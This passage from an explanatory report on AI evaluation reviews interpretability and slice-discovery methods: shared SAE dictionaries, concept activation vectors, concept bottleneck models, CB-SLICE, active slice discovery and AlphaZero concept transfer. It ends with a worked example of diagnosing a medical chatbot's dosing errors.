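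Sharing can also create false matches. Suppose A has a feature for snow and B has one for white ground, which includes sand and pale concrete. Because the two are active on many of the same photos, the penalty on total activation can lead the dictionary to use one feature for both. A slice based on that feature would appear to compare the models on the same concept, although each is responding to a different one. An evaluator should look at inputs on which the two models' contributions to the feature disagree.

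There is also no obvious reason for a second model to fix the instability that Paulo and Belrose found in SAEs. Retraining the dictionary for each new version of a model may change the features that earlier audits used. Keeping the old features and fitting only their directions in the new model preserves the comparison with earlier audits, but leaves out anything that the new model is the first to represent. That omission could be serious for safety, because a new ability or tendency is one of the main things an evaluator would want to find.

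Shared dictionaries therefore seem most useful inside one company, for comparing a model with its immediate predecessor. The company has both models' activations and can check a suspicious feature by testing both models on new inputs. Shared dictionaries are much less suitable for comparing rival companies' models, because the companies would have to give an auditor access to their models' activations.

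## How can human concepts and internal features be used together?

Evaluators need to describe a failure in words to act on it, but the failure may show up first in a model's activations. They can combine human concepts with internal features by looking for a human concept inside a finished model, by building a model that has to use human concepts, or by searching a model's activations and asking people to confirm the findings.

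### Finding a concept inside a model

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, a direction in a model's activations that separates examples of a concept from other inputs. An evaluator could use one to test whether an image classifier uses stripes to recognize zebras.

1. The evaluator collects pictures of striped things and some random pictures. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures of a concept were enough.
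2. The classifier processes all of them, and the evaluator records the activations *h*(*x*) at one layer.
3. A simple linear classifier learns to separate the two sets of activations. The vector *v* at right angles to its boundary is the concept activation vector.
4. For each zebra photo, the evaluator calculates how the image classifier's output for "zebra", *o*(*h*), responds to a small step towards stripes: *S*(*x*) = ∇*o*(*h*(*x*)) · *v*.
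5. The final score is the share of zebra photos for which *S*(*x*) is positive.

A score of 0.9 means that a step towards stripes makes "zebra" more likely in 90% of the zebra photos. The score doesn't measure how much more likely, because it counts only the direction of each change. Even random pictures produce a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They reject a concept if its scores don't differ reliably from 0.5.

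The vector can also serve as a slicing function, as can any other direction in the activations. Comparing error rates on photos with high and low values of *v* · *h*(*x*) shows whether the model makes more errors when stripes are present, while the score measures whether the model's answer responds to stripes.

Kim and colleagues tested the score on networks that could classify a picture by either its content or a caption written on it. They removed the captions to see which of the two each network relied on, and the scores closely matched the results.

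Kim and colleagues also applied the method to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from 0 to 4. A type of aneurysm more typical of grade 2 had a high score among pictures of grade 1, and the model often graded these pictures as 2. The researchers suggest that the score could help experts understand this error. But a high score here means that aneurysms push the model towards grade 1. To explain the error, an evaluator would need to know what pushes the misgraded pictures towards grade 2.

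### When a concept vector misleads

The score can depend on which layer the evaluator chooses. In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) compared scores across layers for many concept-class pairs. In 14% of the pairs for a standard photo classifier, and 23% for a network trained on synthetic shapes, scores from at least a quarter of the layers differed from the rest on whether the concept made the class more or less likely.

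A vector can also represent more than the concept it is named after. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognize striped triangles in pictures where triangles were the only red shapes. "Red" received a high score, although the network correctly classified all 2,374 test pictures with striped triangles and so probably didn't rely on colour. The vectors for "red" and "triangle" pointed in similar directions, so moving towards "red" also meant moving partly towards "triangle".

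The number of random examples matters too. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) reports that the variance of a vector falls roughly in proportion to 1/*N*, where *N* is that number. Using four times as many examples therefore roughly halves the typical deviation. This makes the vector more stable but doesn't separate red from triangles.

The most serious problem for an audit is that a model can represent a concept without using it. In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) trained a skin cancer classifier on photos without a microscope artifact, then added the artifact to the photos used in the audit. The classifier couldn't have learned to rely on the artifact, but concept vectors still gave it substantial importance. A linear probe did too when the artifact appeared mostly in photos of melanoma.

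Their method, ICON, calculates how much of the variation in a layer's activations each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the correct answer. When two concepts overlap, ICON credits the one that contributes more. It gave the artifact less than 1% of the importance in the last two layers of this classifier. In classifiers trained on the artifact, its share of the output rose to as much as 43%. This is a clear improvement, but crediting the stronger concept could hide a real shortcut that is closely correlated with it.

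None of this helps an evaluator who hasn't thought of the right concept. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained models to rely on a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people to judge whether a dog breed classifier was reliable, using one of three kinds of explanation or none. No explanation helped people who had not been warned about such signals. Among people who had been warned, only concept scores helped, and only when the signal was easy to see. Concept vectors are therefore more useful for testing whether a model relies on a suspected signal than for discovering an unknown one.

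### Building a model on human concepts

A concept bottleneck model avoids the question of whether the model uses the concepts, because it has to. One part, *g*, predicts a list of named concepts from the input, and a second part, *f*, predicts the answer from that list alone:

*ĉ* = *g*(*x*) and *ŷ* = *f*(*ĉ*).

A bird classifier might predict "medium size", "black bill" and "lake background" before it predicts "waterbird". Developers need concept labels to train such a classifier, but an evaluator can then change one concept, for example from "lake" to "no lake", and see whether the final prediction changes.

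*CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to find slices. The method works in three steps on the validation inputs that the model got wrong.

First, it looks for the concepts that matter most to those errors. If the model gives a concept a probability *p* of being present, the concept's score is

(1 − *p*) × *D*(answer with the concept absent, original answer) + *p* × *D*(answer with it present, original answer),

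where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the predicted probabilities change. CB-SLICE averages the scores over the errors in each class and keeps the ten highest-scoring concepts per class.

The method then clusters the errors by the model's confidence in those concepts. Like Domino, it uses a mixture model, with extra terms that favour groups whose members share both the true concepts and the predicted ones.

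To explain a cluster, CB-SLICE changes each concept again and measures how much this affects the input's membership in the cluster. The concepts with the largest effect become the cluster's keywords, and the evaluator can see whether the model predicted each one correctly.

The scoring step can rank a confident mistake about a concept low even if it caused the error. In these experiments, *f* receives each concept as a yes or no, so setting a concept to the value the model already predicted changes nothing. The score is therefore the effect of reversing the concept multiplied by the probability the model gave to the opposite value. If the model gives a 99% probability to a lake that isn't there, CB-SLICE multiplies the effect by only 0.01. CB-SLICE did find confident mistakes in pictures of digits, but that dataset has only nine concepts, so the limit of ten per class removed none.

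Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with earlier methods on four datasets with known weak groups. The table covers bottleneck models whose two parts they trained one after the other, and it shows the share of the ten top-ranked inputs that belonged to the true group.

| Task | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds or waterbirds | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
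| Men or women | 0.92 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.00 |
| Cats or dogs | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Sum of two digits | 0.95 | 0.44 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.05 |

CB-SLICE has an advantage in this comparison because it looks only at errors. The two known weak groups in the bird data (landbirds on water and waterbirds on land) make up about 5% of the validation photos but about 44% of the errors, calculated from the accuracies that Konforti and colleagues report. A method that ignored the concepts would also do much better if it started from the errors, and Konforti and colleagues agree that starting there probably explains part of CB-SLICE's better results. Running Domino on the errors alone would show how much the concepts add.

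Starting from errors also gives every slice an error rate of 100%, so an evaluator still has to collect the successes that match the keywords.

### Do errors come from mispredicted concepts?

CB-SLICE is based on the premise that a bottleneck model's errors come from mispredicted concepts, and some of them do. One slice contained landbirds that the model wrongly predicted to be medium-sized, and about 94% of the birds labelled "medium size" are waterbirds. In another slice, the model misclassified a handwritten 3 as a 2 and got the sum wrong.

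But Konforti and colleagues also found slices in which the model had predicted every keyword correctly. They had coloured 90% of the pictures of two ones red. When the digits weren't red, the model recognized both ones but still gave the wrong sum. The training set had only 25 such pictures, so *f* had hardly learned to handle that combination. The premise is therefore false for these errors, but CB-SLICE is still useful because it shows which part of the model needs more training.

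These experiments don't test the premise in the harder case, where the necessary concept isn't on the list. Their lists contained "red", the bird backgrounds and the other concepts that defined the known weak groups. Suppose a stop-sign detector has a bottleneck with "red", "eight-sided" and "white letters", but not "snow". If snow covers the letters, the detector will predict "no white letters", and CB-SLICE will report that as the keyword. Someone who looks at the photos will probably notice the snow. But because *f* receives only a short list of named properties, a bottleneck also makes the model more likely to merge groups that need different answers, as the skin classifier did with eczema and lymphoma.

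ICON provides a partial check on the list of concepts by measuring how much of a layer's variation they leave unexplained. A large unexplained share is a reason to look further, because the list may be missing an important concept. However, the layer may also represent a listed concept in a way that a linear method can't detect.

A bottleneck model can also fail differently from the model a company wants to use. The table gives Konforti and colleagues' accuracy figures, in percent, for ordinary networks and bottleneck models on four weak groups.

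| Group | Ordinary network | Bottleneck, parts trained in turn | Bottleneck, parts trained together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on water | 83.2 | 81.9 | 80.6 |
| Waterbirds on land | 75.0 | 47.7 | 63.6 |
| Cats outdoors | 68.0 | 56.0 | 38.0 |
| Dogs indoors | 76.0 | 48.0 | 42.0 |

Three of these groups have 50 photos or fewer, so the figures are rough, but the bottleneck models did worse on all four. A company that builds a bottleneck model just to debug an ordinary network may spend time on failures the network doesn't have.

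### Asking people to confirm a slice

People don't have to supply the concepts in advance if they can recognize them in examples. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* starts from a single error. GPT-5 said that Montreal is further north than London, perhaps because Montreal is colder. A search could propose a similar question, such as whether someone moving from Ulaanbaatar to Paris is going north or south. GPT-5 got that wrong too. An annotator only has to confirm that the two errors are of the same kind. SemSlicer, by contrast, needs a description of the slice before it can start.

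The researchers tested the idea on online comments from a toxicity dataset. They trained a small classifier to recognize a slice using either Llama 3.1 8B's activations or sparse autoencoder features. After each round, the method selected more comments to label. Selecting those with the least certain predictions worked better than selecting varied or random comments.

Comments about women or Christians needed only a few hundred labels. Slices defined by readers' reactions, such as "disagree" and "sad", were much harder, probably because comments about Christians share vocabulary, while readers can disagree with a comment on any topic. The table shows the best results for "disagree".

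| Input | Slice classifier | Accuracy | Labels used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | Neural network | 85.8% | 250 |
| Raw activations | Support vector machine | 81.0% | 3,500 |
| SAE features | Neural network | 82.2% | 1,460 |
| SAE features | Support vector machine | 83.0% | 1,000 |

A neural network trained on raw activations gave the best result, 85.8%, but needed careful tuning. The support vector machine, a simpler classifier, did better with SAE features than with raw activations and needed far fewer labels.

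These accuracies are hard to judge because the study doesn't report how common the slice is. If 80% of the comments were outside it, a classifier that always answered "no" would score 80%. The labels came with the dataset, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can recognize a slice that has no name yet. The researchers also didn't measure whether Llama makes more errors on these slices.

### Can people learn a model's concepts?

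Researchers can use chess to test whether people can learn a concept from a model without a description. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) still found many human chess concepts in its activations. This overlap may shrink in a network's deeper layers. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) studied a different chess model that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers represented human concepts with up to 85% accuracy, but its deeper layers did so with only 50% to 65%.

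Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They picked positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves. For each position, they compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with worse lines it had considered. They then looked for the vector *v* with the smallest total size of entries such that

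*v* · *h*(chosen line at move *t*) ≥ *v* · *h*(worse line at move *t*), for every move *t*.

This produced many candidate vectors, which they filtered in two steps. For each vector, they first trained a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that fitted the vector and tested whether it improved on other such positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then kept only the vectors they could reconstruct better from AlphaZero's games than from human games, which removed 27.1% of the rest.

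Four of the world's top grandmasters, including current and former world champions, each studied three or four of the remaining concepts. Without being told what the concepts were, they solved four puzzles per concept, saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
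| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues report that the average improvement was statistically significant, but the split between concepts is less convincing. If studying had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, would occur about 11% of the time.

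More importantly, no comparison group studied AlphaZero's moves in unrelated positions, so the grandmasters may simply have learned to look for strange moves. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players at this level are less susceptible to it. The earlier preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes grandmasters who mentioned AlphaZero's move but chose another. These players may have had the idea but lacked confidence in it.

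The study makes it plausible that experts can learn something useful from examples of an unnamed concept, but it doesn't show that they learned the particular concepts. Evaluators could run a stricter test on a slice by having one group study inputs on which a feature is active and another group study a random selection. Both groups would then sort new inputs. If the first group did clearly better, its members could recognize the slice even if they couldn't describe it.

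### From a cluster to a decision

Suppose a company's chatbot answers questions about medicine doses. Pharmacists have checked 20,000 of its answers and found 6% wrong. The evaluator searches half of these questions and sets the other half aside.

The evaluator clusters the chatbot's activations on all the questions in the first half, not only the errors. One group contains 150 questions with 45 errors, a rate of 30%. Three people separately read a mix of errors and successes from this group and describe what the errors share. Two write "about an elderly person" and the third writes "asked for someone else".

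Next, the evaluator has a language model check all 10,000 questions against both descriptions, and people check a sample of its decisions.

| Questions | Number | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| About an elderly person | 900 | 90 | 10% |
| About an elderly person, asked by that person | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| About an elderly person, asked by someone else | 300 | 60 | 20% |
| Asked for someone else, any age | 500 | 100 | 20% |
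| All except those asked for someone else | 9,500 | 500 | 5.3% |

Most people chose the wrong description. The chatbot does badly when anyone asks on another person's behalf, but well when elderly people ask for themselves. The cluster also made the problem look worse than it is, since the error rate on all questions asked for someone else is 20%, not 30%.

The evaluator then turns to the half set aside. It has 480 questions asked for someone else, and the chatbot got 77 of them (16%) wrong, compared with 5.5% of the other questions. The gap is smaller than before but far too large to be due to chance.

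To find the cause, the evaluator rewrites 200 of these questions so that the patient asks, and leaves every medical detail unchanged. The chatbot gets 32 of the originals wrong but only 12 of the rewritten versions. So asking on a patient's behalf causes many of the errors, perhaps because the chatbot confuses the patient with the person asking. The company can have the chatbot confirm the patient's age and weight before it gives a dose, then repeat the test on new questions. It can also fit a concept vector to the labelled questions and use it to flag similar questions from users with little extra compute, provided that people check the flagged questions.

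The search also found an internal feature that predicts failure but that nobody can name. In the half set aside, the feature is active on 200 questions, and the chatbot got 34 of them (17%) wrong. Readers gave the feature three different descriptions, but when the evaluator collected all the questions that fitted each one, the error rates were ordinary, so all three descriptions are wrong.

The company can still use a feature it can't explain. If pharmacists review the 200 answers for which the feature is active, they will catch 34 of the 600 errors in this half, compared with about 12 if they review 200 answers at random. The company should also tell buyers that the error rate is about 17% on 2% of questions, for unknown reasons, and give examples of those questions. It shouldn't claim to know the cause or base a rule for users on a guessed description of the feature. After an update, it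 should keep the old model and use its feature to select new questions for testing.

How long the company can wait to describe the feature depends on how harmful the errors are. If most of them are slightly low doses of a mild painkiller, review by pharmacists may be enough in the meantime. If they include fatal doses, the company should stop the chatbot from answering whenever the feature is active, even though nobody can yet say what those questions have in common.
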